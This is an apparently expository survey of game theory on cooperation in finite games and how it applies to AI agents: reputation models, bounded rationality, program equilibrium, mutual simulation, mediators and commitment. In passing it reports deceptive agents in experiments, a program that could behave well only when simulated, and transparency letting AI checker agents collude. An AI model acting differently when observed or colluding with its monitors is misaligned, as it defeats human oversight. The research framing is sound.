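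Suppose the game has two more moves with the same pattern of payoffs: (6,5) if Ann takes at move 5, (5,8) if Bob takes at move 6, and (8,7) if both always pass. At move 3, Ann faces the same choice as at move 1 of the shorter game, so she needs a probability of only one ninth to keep passing. At move 2, an ordinary Bob can therefore pass more often and still leave her with that probability. The overall chance that Bob passes there becomes 9*d*, which reaches one third when *d* is 1/27. Each further move for Bob divides the required prior by three. In a hundred-move game, where Bob has fifty moves, the required prior is less than one in 10²³.

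With a prior of 1% in that game, Ann and Bob both pass for certain through move 91. At move 92 Bob takes with an overall probability of 19%, and play usually ends soon afterwards. With the same prior, they pass for certain until the last nine moves whatever the length of the game, so in a thousand-move game they would do so through move 991.

### Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proved a similar result for a game with simultaneous moves. Suppose Bob assigns a small probability δ to Ann being a program that can only play tit-for-tat. A rational Ann knows she isn't this program, but she can imitate it.

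If she ever departs from tit-for-tat, she reveals that she is rational. Both players then defect in every remaining round, by the usual backward induction argument. She can therefore gain from departing in only one round.

Her gain from imitating has no such limit. Bob can always cooperate until Ann defects, and defect from then on. If she is the tit-for-tat program, this earns him the rewards of cooperation in every remaining round, so its expected value grows with the number of rounds left. His equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. A rational Ann who plays tit-for-tat never falls behind Bob by more than a fixed amount, so she prefers to keep imitating when enough rounds are left.

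Kreps and colleagues calculate how many rounds are enough. They set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0, and write *a* for a lone defector's payoff and *b* for a lone cooperator's. Ann plays tit-for-tat for certain while more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ rounds remain. The payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used earlier correspond to *a* = 2 and *b* = −½, so the threshold is 6/δ + 2, or 602 rounds if δ is 1%.

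The number of rounds in which anyone defects also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Some equilibria include early defections, but in any equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without harming the other, both players cooperate until at most 603 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, they cooperate for at least about 94% of the game. The true limit may be much lower than 603, because Kreps and colleagues regard their limits as loose. For one set of payoffs, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Ann is certain to be the tit-for-tat program, though Bob should then defect only in the last one.

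The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Suppose Bob knows that Ann is rational, but Ann isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too. Kreps and colleagues extend this to longer chains, in which Bob isn't sure that Ann knows that he knows, and so on. Cooperation lasts until near the end as long as Ann's rationality is not common knowledge.

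Not every doubt sustains cooperation, though. Suppose Ann definitely has the standard payoffs, but Bob might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting her. Ann will still defect in the last round. Bob gains nothing by cooperating alone, so he will defect too, even if he enjoys mutual cooperation. Backward induction then leads both to defect in every earlier round. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, an equilibrium with long cooperation exists, but so do equilibria without it.

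### Reputation in the chain-store game

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, apply the idea to Selten's chain store. They credit Rosenthal with first suggesting that the paradox depends on the competitors' certainty about the store. In their model, the competitors assign a small probability to the store being "strong", meaning it prefers a price war to accommodating an entrant.

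Let *b* be the chance of a price war at which a competitor is indifferent about entering. If *n* towns remain, including its own, a competitor stays out when the probability that the store is strong is above *bⁿ*. This threshold shrinks geometrically as *n* grows, as in the centipede example, with *b* in place of one third.

With the chain-store payoffs given earlier, *b* is one half, because a competitor that enters gives up a certain payoff of 1 for either 2 or 0. In the twenty-town game, a probability of about one in a million that the store is strong is enough to keep the first competitor out. If the probability is 10%, the first seventeen competitors stay out and the eighteenth enters. An ordinary store then fights with probability one third. If the store fights, the probability that it is strong rises to one quarter, and the nineteenth competitor is indifferent about entering.

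The ordinary store expects to earn 5 in each of the first seventeen towns and an average of 2 in each of the last three, for a total of 91, compared with 40 under backward induction with full information. Nobody enters in the first seventeen towns because the store would fight, with certainty in the first sixteen and with a probability of about 78% in the seventeenth.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), the competitors suspect that the store may be following a simple rule, either always to fight or always to share the market. A store that isn't following a rule would earn more in any single town by sharing the market there. In Selten's game the competitors learn nothing from a price war, but with even the smallest doubt, past conduct becomes evidence about what the store will do next. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that a price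 war happens, but the chance that one would deter the next competitor does not.

### The choice of odd type

In all these models, the result depends on what kind of irrational player the others have in mind. In the four-move game, suppose the odd type of Bob passes at move 2 but takes at move 4. Ann would then take at move 3 against either type, so an ordinary Bob would gain nothing by imitating the odd one. To pass at move 1, Ann would need a prior of one third that Bob is the odd type, three times as high as before. If the odd type always took, no prior would make her pass.

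Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, turn this into a general objection. They show that when a two-player game is repeated often enough, an arbitrarily small probability of a suitably chosen odd type can support almost any average payoffs, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold them to. In their simpler construction, the odd type follows a fixed pattern as long as everyone has kept to it. After any departure, it plays an equilibrium of the one-round game until the end.

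In the prisoner's dilemma, the pattern could be that Bob always cooperates while Ann defects in every second round. Ann would average 4 and Bob 1.5, which Bob would accept because constant mutual defection would bring him only 1. So reputation models explain how cooperation could survive a known last round, but by themselves they don't predict it. Fudenberg and Maskin accept that the models may still be useful to someone who can argue that some odd types are more plausible than others.

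One way to make that argument is to examine the actual population of players. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, puts rational players into an evolving population that also contains tit-for-tat players, so the doubt in Kreps and colleagues' model reflects a real mixture of opponents. For AI agents, the corresponding evidence would be a survey of the agents in use, including how many keep passing or cooperating near the end of a game.

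Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect and allows just as wide a range of outcomes. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds allows equilibria that approximate any outcome giving each player at least what they can secure on their own.

### Agents that ignore small gains

Roy Radner instead modeled players who have no doubts about each other but ignore very small gains. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

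*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) explains Radner's 1986 result for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Bob will cooperate through round *k*, or until Ann defects, and then defect until the end. Ann's best reply is to start defecting in round *k*, one round before he does. If she plans to cooperate until the last round instead, she misses a gain of 2 in round *k* and loses 1 in the next round, when he defects and she doesn't. She loses at most 3 points in total, whatever *k* is, which is 0.3 a round over ten rounds and 0.003 a round over a thousand. But if she defects far too early, she can lose 2 points in every remaining round.

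An otherwise rational agent that ignores tiny average gains can cooperate almost to the end of a long game. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) finds the same for a class of smooth games, and also finds that behaviour near the end hardly depends on the amount of irrationality assumed. Laboratory results from Friedman and Oprea fit this account. The two researchers divided a fixed 60-second period into between two and sixty rounds while keeping the total stakes constant. Cooperation between their human subjects rose with the number of rounds, from a little above zero to nearly the level they found in continuous time.

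However, the result depends on when the agent measures the gain. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) gives an example in which defecting in the last round brings 1 extra point. A player who discounts future payoffs regards that point as negligible at the start of a long game, but by the last round it is worth a full point. If players have to be within ε of their best payoff, measured when they choose, they defect in every round for any ε below 1. A re-optimising agent measures its gains when it chooses, so it can't rely on having found them negligible earlier.

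Mailath and colleagues note that Radner also considered players who average their payoffs over the remaining rounds. If defecting first gains a player 2, and players are willing to forgo an average gain of up to 0.1 per round, they could cooperate until about twenty rounds remain.

The four-move game has no discounting or averaging. If both players always pass, the only profitable change is for Bob to take at move 4, which gains him 1. A tolerance of one point is therefore enough to support (6,5). With a smaller tolerance, Bob takes at move 4 and, unless the players randomise, the rest of the game unravels. Making the game longer doesn't reduce the tolerance needed, because taking at the last move still gains a full point.

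### Machines too small to count the rounds

A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The automaton's size is its number of states.

The "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, needs only two states. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth needs ten, because the machine has to distinguish round 10 from every earlier round. Suppose Ann and Bob play ten rounds and can use any machine with two to nine states. If both use the grim strategy, they cooperate in every round and get 30 each. Neither can do better by switching machines, because no allowed machine can cooperate until the last round and then defect. A nine-state machine can start defecting in round 9, but it then gets 5 and 1, the same total as two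 more rounds of cooperation.

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that cooperation can survive even when the machines are much larger than this. His *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the result exactly. For any positive whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within 1/*k* of mutual cooperation. A later version limits the size of only one machine, and that limit can grow with the number of rounds as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. Machines of exponential size can carry out every strategy in the original game, so equilibrium play returns to constant defection.

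A machine with *T*² states has more than enough states to count to *T*, so inability to count can't be the whole explanation. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual method as "exhausting" the machine. The players follow a pattern so complicated that keeping up with it takes all of a machine's capacity, leaving none to exploit the last round. The paper also objects that any noise would make such a pattern collapse.

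This limit fits modern AI agents poorly. A program of a few lines can count to a million, and a language model doesn't have to count if its instructions state which round it is in. Measuring complexity by the length of a program may be more realistic than counting states. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* reports a 2005 result by Lacôte that, under this measure, players can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game if and only if the complexity of one player's strategy is well below the number of rounds. But an agent with a large memory would exceed that limit in any game of ordinary length.

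### Agents that look a few moves ahead

In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995), Philippe Jehiel studies two players who take turns and can't foresee the end of the game. Each chooses the action that maximises its average payoff over a fixed number of coming periods. In a limited-forecast equilibrium, the players' forecasts for those periods are correct. Such equilibria always exist when the players have finitely many actions, and play in them eventually cycles.

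Later versions also give players a vague view of what lies beyond their horizon. *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998) models this view as random variation in how players assess their prospects. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) applies this approach to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds that short foresight can sometimes lead to cooperation.

These games have no fixed last round, which matters a great deal. Suppose instead that a centipede game has a hundred moves, and that each player can see only one move beyond their own but always forecasts it correctly. Bob takes at move 100. Ann foresees this and takes at move 99, Bob foresees that and takes at move 98, and so on back to move 1. Through this chain of correct forecasts, the last move affects every earlier one, even though Ann can't see it from move 1.

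Short foresight can protect cooperation in a finite game only if the players' forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose both players assume that passing will continue until they can see the last of the game's 100 moves, and only then solve the rest of the game. If they can see four moves, including the current one, Ann takes at move 97. If they can see ten, she takes at move 91, and if they can see the whole game, she takes at move 1.

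### Whether better prediction removes the doubt

As this last example suggests, more capable agents should stop cooperating sooner when their cooperation depends on a failure to calculate, because more memory and longer foresight both remove obstacles to backward induction. A tolerance for small losses, however, is part of the agent's goals, so a very capable agent could still have it by design.

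Competition also may not favour longer foresight. Heller (2015) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which players choose how far in advance they learn when the game will end, and each has some chance of seeing the other's choice. If that chance is neither too low nor too high, the only evolutionarily stable outcome with efficient play in the early stages is a mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead.

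Reputation models depend on doubt about the opponent, and better prediction might remove that doubt. In the earlier four-move game, there is a one-quarter chance that Bob is a passer. If Ann has a test that identifies his type perfectly before move 1, and both players know she has it, an ordinary Bob can't fool her. She takes immediately against him and gets 2, and passes throughout against a passer and gets 6.

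| | Ann's average payoff | Ordinary Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has no test | 3.25 | 4 |
| Ann has a test, and Bob knows it | 3 | 1 |
| Ann has a test, and Bob doesn't suspect it | 3.75 | 3.33 |

When Bob knows about the test, both Ann and an ordinary Bob do worse than they did without it. Ann learns which passers she can trust to the end, but she no longer benefits from ordinary Bobs imitating them. With these payoffs, a test that Bob knows about leaves Ann worse off whenever the prior is above one fifth and below 1.

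Ann gains from the test if Bob doesn't suspect that she has it. Even if she learns that he is an ordinary Bob, she can pass, because Bob thinks she is unsure and so will pass two thirds of the time. When he passes, she takes at move 3 and leaves him with 3. Bob's knowledge of the test, rather than Ann's better information, makes the game unravel.

For AI agents, then, predictive accuracy matters less than whether each agent knows how accurate the other is. Even if two agents have each worked out that the other is an ordinary maximiser, they can still cooperate for most of a long game if one of them isn't sure that the other has worked it out. Better prediction may also confirm a doubt instead of removing it. If one agent in nine keeps passing, an agent with better statistics but no way to recognise individuals will arrive at a prior of one ninth, which is just enough for Ann to pass.

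## Policies fixed in advance and open to inspection

So far, Ann and Bob have mostly chosen each move when they reached it. If Bob chooses this way, an accurate forecast of his moves doesn't help the players cooperate, because he will take at move 4 and the game unravels as before.

Suppose that before the game starts, Bob commits to a policy that he can't change and Ann can read. If the policy is to pass at both of his moves, Ann gets 6 by passing throughout and at most 4 by doing anything else. She therefore passes, and Bob gets 5, compared with 1 under backward induction. He can do slightly better with a policy that passes at move 2 and takes at move 4 with a probability just under two thirds. Ann then gets just over 4 on average by passing at move 3, so she still passes, and Bob gets about 5.67 on average.

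Bob gains here by giving up an option he would later have wanted to use. A forecast alone can't make him give it up. This is consistent with backward induction, because fixing a policy is the first move of a larger game, and solving that game backwards leads Bob to bind himself and Ann to pass.

It also matters which player can commit. If only Ann can bind herself, her best policy is to pass at move 1 and to pass at move 3 with a probability just over one third, which is enough to make Bob pass at move 2. She gets about 3.67 and he gets about 4. They can't reach (6,5) this way, because that outcome requires Bob to give up a point at move 4.

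### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz described a game in which two players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Both players therefore commit at the same time, and each commitment can depend on the other player's program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

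Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program that passes at every move if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise takes at its first opportunity. The program needs its own text to make the comparison, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programmers can write code that reproduces itself. Both programs find a match and pass at every move, so the game ends at (6,5). If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program takes at move 2, so she gets at most 2. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program takes at move 1 and he gets 1.

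The players can use the same method for other outcomes by changing what the programs do when they match.

| Outcome if the programs match | Ann's best payoff from switching | Bob's best payoff from switching | Program equilibrium? | Sacrifice that needs a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | None |
| 1, 4 | 2 | 1 | No | – |
| 4, 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Bob gives up 1 at move 2 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Ann gives up 1 at move 3 |
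| 6, 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Bob gives up 1 at move 4 |

(1,4) cannot be the equilibrium outcome every time, because Ann can always get 2 by taking immediately. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states Tennenholtz's general theorem that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach with independent strategies, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. (1,4) can therefore occur some of the time. If Ann always passes, and Bob takes at move 2 half the time and at move 4 otherwise, he averages 5 and she averages 2, the same as she would get by taking immediately. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria support the same outcomes as endless repetition of a game.

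The threat in these programs needs no commitment, because taking at the first opportunity is already the backward-induction strategy. The players need commitment only for the sacrifices in the last column.

Inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Taking immediately is still an equilibrium, and the players disagree about the best outcome, which is (6,5) for Ann and (3,6) for Bob. If each submits the program for their own preferred outcome, the program texts don't match and the game ends at (2,1).

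### Recognising cooperation in different code

Comparing texts is a brittle test, because two programs that implement the same idea will defect against each other if their programmers named a variable differently. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the identity test back to papers from the 1980s and replaces it with a search for a proof. The paper's program FairBot cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

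In the four-move game, the equivalent program would pass throughout if it could prove that the other program will pass throughout against it, and would otherwise take at its first opportunity. Ann's program therefore needs a proof about Bob's, which is looking for a proof about hers. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

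If the statement "both programs pass throughout" has a proof, each program's proof search can find a proof that the other passes, so both pass and the statement is true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, so both searches succeed and both programs pass.

FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and no opponent can exploit it as long as its formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful. Their PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, before it cooperates, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

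A real program can't search for proofs forever. In 2022, Critch and colleagues showed that a version limited to proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalized this resource-limited theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

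Proofs about real opponents are much harder to find. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Even ordinary code can be too difficult to prove things about. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The three highest-placed entries ignored that code and played randomly.

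A program can predict its opponent by running the opponent's code instead of proving what it will do. If both programs try this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that with a small probability cooperates without simulating, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, two such programs in the four-move game would start a chain of 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain passes without simulating, and each earlier one copies it. If Bob instead submitted a program that passes at move 2 and takes at move 4, he would get 6 when Ann's program passed without simulating and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25.

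This method works on code that nobody can interpret, but it fails with three or more players because each simulation may start several others. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation they run. The programs can then support any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers.

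### When only one player can look, or neither sees clearly

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, at a cost. In its main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could instead tell it to steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can test the AI for $7,000, then in one equilibrium she tests it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing, and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

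The same analysis works in the four-move game. Suppose Ann can pay 0.1 before move 1 to simulate Bob and learn his policy. In one equilibrium, she does this a third of the time and otherwise passes throughout. Bob chooses a policy of passing throughout 90% of the time, and a policy of passing at move 2 and taking at move 4 the other 10%. Ann gets 5.7 on average and Bob gets 5. If the simulation cost half as much, Bob would choose the second policy only 5% of the time, but Ann would simulate just as often, because her rate has to keep him indifferent between his two policies. Taking immediately is still an equilibrium too.

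Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't tell when someone is simulating it, or at least can't act on it. Otherwise Bob's program could pass in the simulation but take in the real game. They also show that simulation can leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

A simulation also can't reveal the result of a future coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines this limit and suggests that a player who wants to be trusted might make his robot easier to understand or pay part of the cost of simulating it. Bob would have reason to do the same in the four-move game, because Ann passes only if she has some assurance about his later moves.

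Agents may know even less about each other, perhaps only that they belong to the same family of models. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies cooperation between policies that are given information about how similar they are instead of each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues let a program receive any partial information about its opponent. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that survived when better-scoring programs became more common. The researchers regard this as a danger where cooperation means collusion, for example between AI agents meant to check each other's work.

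In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013), each player believes that a change in her plan might leak and lead the other to change his, even though neither submits code. The paper describes two firms that can cooperate or sue each other, where suing brings a small gain *r* and being sued costs *p*. If a firm thinks that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would respond by suing too, it prefers to cooperate when *p*ε is greater than *r*.

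Common belief in rationality rules out very little for such players. It eliminates a strategy only if the worst outcome of some alternative is better than the strategy's best outcome, and this eliminates nothing in the four-move game. For example, taking immediately always gives Ann 2, but it doesn't eliminate always passing, which could give her 6. If each player must also get at least as much as they can guarantee themselves, the possible outcomes are the same four that identical programs can support.

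Suppose Bob plans to pass throughout and considers switching to a plan of taking at move 4. Switching would get him 6 if Ann didn't find out, and 3 if she found out in time to take at move 3. He should keep his original plan if the chance of a leak is above one third. But this assumes that at move 4 he will follow the plan he chooses now. Once he gets there, Ann has no moves left and a leak can't hurt him, so he will take if he re-optimises. Ann can work this out at move 3 without any leak.

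### From one-shot games to sequential ones

Most of this theory concerns one-shot games, in which each player acts once.

| Approach | Work | Games covered |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing code | Tennenholtz | One-shot games |
| Searching for proofs | Barasz and colleagues | One-shot prisoner's dilemma |
| Simulating each other | Cooper and colleagues | One-shot games |
| One player simulating the other | Kovařík and colleagues | One-shot games with two players |
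| Leaks of a change in plan | Halpern and Pass | One-shot games |
| Disclosing committed moves | Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) | Sequential games in which two players alternate |

The one-shot results apply to the four-move game if each program chooses a complete strategy at the start and follows it. The commitment must then last for the whole game, rather than only a moment as in a one-shot game. Halpern and Pass considered modelling leaks as moves in a sequential game, but found it hard to say what a player "intends" if she can change her plan after each leak. The number of leaks and responses would also have no limit.

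*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, by Artemov and Prud'homme, is about sequential games in which one player truthfully reveals some of the future moves he has committed to. The other player is cautious and chooses the move with the highest guaranteed payoff. A cautious Ann takes at move 1, because passing guarantees her only 1. If Bob reveals that he will pass at move 2, she passes and then takes at move 3, which gives him 3. If he also reveals that he will pass at move 4, she passes throughout and he gets 5.

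Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in a game where each player makes *n* binary decisions, *n* disclosures are enough to produce any outcome that disclosure can produce. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, but Bob only has to reveal his moves along one path. The theorem depends on the disclosures being binding. If Bob re-optimised, he could truthfully reveal only that he would take at move 4.

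Disclosure can also fail if the players don't know who has read what. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) distinguish between knowing another player's strategy, knowing that someone else knows it, and common knowledge of it. They describe a move in the cooperative card game Hanabi that a player can safely make only if she knows that her partner knows her strategy. Similarly, unless Bob expects Ann to read his policy before move 1, he has no reason to bind himself to passing.

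### Language models that read programs and strategies

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can make inspection practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness.

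Predicting cooperation with an unconditional cooperator is easier than predicting what two programs will do when each reads the other. Even with 88% accuracy, a predictor could easily miss a program's single late defection.

In a further experiment, agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play on their behalf. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the non-deceptive agents, but exploited them only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

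One agent can't make much sense of another's neural weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having agents write their policies as readable code. A language model repeatedly rewrites each agent's code in response to the other's. The method solved several coordination games and a sequential foraging task. The players in these games mostly want the same thing, so the games are a weak test of whether code can sustain a promise like Bob's.

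Glass ran a tournament without code, in which the players were nine short strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one strategy could share a sum equally with another or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided which choice the first strategy implied. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, finished first. The strategy that always shares finished eighth, and the one that always keeps the whole sum finished last, because only the strategy that always shares would share with it.

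Two copies of Mirror could both share or both take without contradiction, and the model decided that they should share. Barasz and colleagues needed Löb's theorem to resolve the same kind of circularity. A language model can resolve it by judgment and can recognise a cooperative strategy however it is worded, but it may also misread one.

### Mediators and contracts

Agents can also cooperate without reading each other if they both trust a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language-model agents, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four one-shot social dilemmas. In one condition, players could hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depended on which other players had also delegated. In another, they could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on their actions. The models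 proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Other conditions repeated the game, with no known last round, with either the same partner or changing partners.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which better-performing models became more common.

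| Condition | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with a record of past play | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that mediators and contracts can support, in subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. As with program equilibrium, the bad outcome remains possible, since everyone can still reject the contract and defect. The experiments didn't include dilemmas that themselves unfold over several moves.

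In the four-move game, a mediator could pass at every move if both players delegated to it, and take at the first opportunity for a player who delegated alone. This has the same effect as the identical programs but doesn't require comparing code.

A contract instead changes the payoffs and leaves the players free to re-optimise. Suppose Bob agrees to pay Ann 2 if he takes at move 4, which changes that outcome from (3,6) to (5,4). Backward induction now prescribes the opposite action at every move.

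| Move | Player | Payoff from taking | Payoff from passing, given the later choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bob | 4 | 5 | Pass |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 6 | Pass |
| 2 | Bob | 4 | 5 | Pass |
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 6 | Pass |

The game ends at (6,5), and Bob never has to pay the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if Bob is sure someone will enforce it. If he thinks the chance of enforcement is only 50%, the penalty has to be above 2.

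### What could make an AI policy binding

Duclaux and colleagues count software, model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as possible commitment devices, though some bind more tightly than others. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* gives the example of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain such as Ethereum and can inspect one another. A smart contract could also hold Bob's 2 points as a deposit and release them only if he passes at move 4.

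Published weights are less reassuring, even if they never change, because Ann would also have to inspect the model's instructions, memory and tools and know that they will stay the same. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people could treat the instructions as the program and the model as its interpreter. Instructions are much easier to read than weights, but Ann would still have to trust the model to follow them at move 4.

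One objection is that Bob can change his policy after Ann inspects it. This happened routinely in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, where agents saw each other's previous program before writing a new one. Only about 10% of the new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. An agent that assumed its opponent would reuse the same program in the next match would often have been wrong.

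Changing a policy does no harm if the other program hasn't finished reading it, because that program will read the new version. A change is dangerous between the inspection and the last move that the promise covers. This period can be very short in a one-shot game, but if Ann inspects Bob's policy before move 1, the policy has to stay fixed until move 4. She could inspect it again before move 3, but he could still change it after that.

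The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Bob has promised to pass throughout, but Ann thinks he will be able to replace his policy before move 4 with probability *s*. Passing at move 3 is then worth 3*s* + 6(1 − *s*) = 6 − 3*s* to her. If *s* is below two thirds, this is more than the 4 she would get by taking, so she should pass even if she thinks the promise is somewhat more likely to fail than to hold. Bob passes at move 2 in either case, because he will get 5 if he is still bound at move 4 and 6 if he isn't.

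Bob would do best if Ann believed he couldn't change his policy when in fact he could. His assurance is therefore poor evidence, and so is a copy of his code that he supplies. Ann needs evidence he can't easily fake, such as a deposit held by someone else, or confirmation from an operator she trusts that the program she read is the one that will make the move.

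## When an agent's choice is evidence about its opponent's

Suppose Ann and Bob are copies of one program and play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither can make a binding promise or read the other's policy. Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, but identical programs that receive identical inputs and use no randomness will choose alike. So when Ann decides on a move, she also learns what Bob will do. Backward induction assumes that the players' choices are independent. Ann's and Bob's choices are causally independent, but each is evidence about the other, and decision theorists disagree about whether Ann should take that evidence into account when she chooses.

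### Three rules for choosing against a copy

Under causal decision theory, Ann should choose the move with the best effects. Her move does not affect Bob's, so she gives his cooperation the same probability *p* whatever she does. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), her expected payoff is 3*p* if she cooperates and 1 + 4*p* if she defects, so defecting is better for every value of *p*.

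Under evidential decision theory, she uses the probability of Bob's move given each of her own. Against an exact copy, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1, so she cooperates. She can also have reason to cooperate with an inexact copy. If the chance that Bob chooses as she does is *c*, whichever move she makes, cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*c*, so she should cooperate if *c* is above five sevenths, or about 71%.

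An agent that follows a policy-level rule evaluates its whole policy, or the procedure that generates its moves, instead of a single move. Under functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of its procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where the same procedure runs. Under an updateless rule, the agent chooses a policy as if it had not yet learned which position it occupies. Both recommend cooperating with a copy, because the same procedure produces both moves.

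### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of learning agents on the evidential rule. In the standard theory, an agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. In the new theory, an agent predicts its observations and its own actions as a single stream. Each of its hypotheses, called a universe, describes the agent's policy together with everything else, including other agents. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after its own actions as well as its observations.

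An agent has coupled beliefs when it treats its own policy as evidence about the rest of the universe. Its prior probability *w*(π, ν) of a policy π and an environment ν is then not the product *w*(π)*w*(ν). If it is the product, the agent behaves like a conventional Bayesian agent. Coupled beliefs violate own-action independence, the condition that Battigalli and colleagues used to recover backward induction in the two-firm game.

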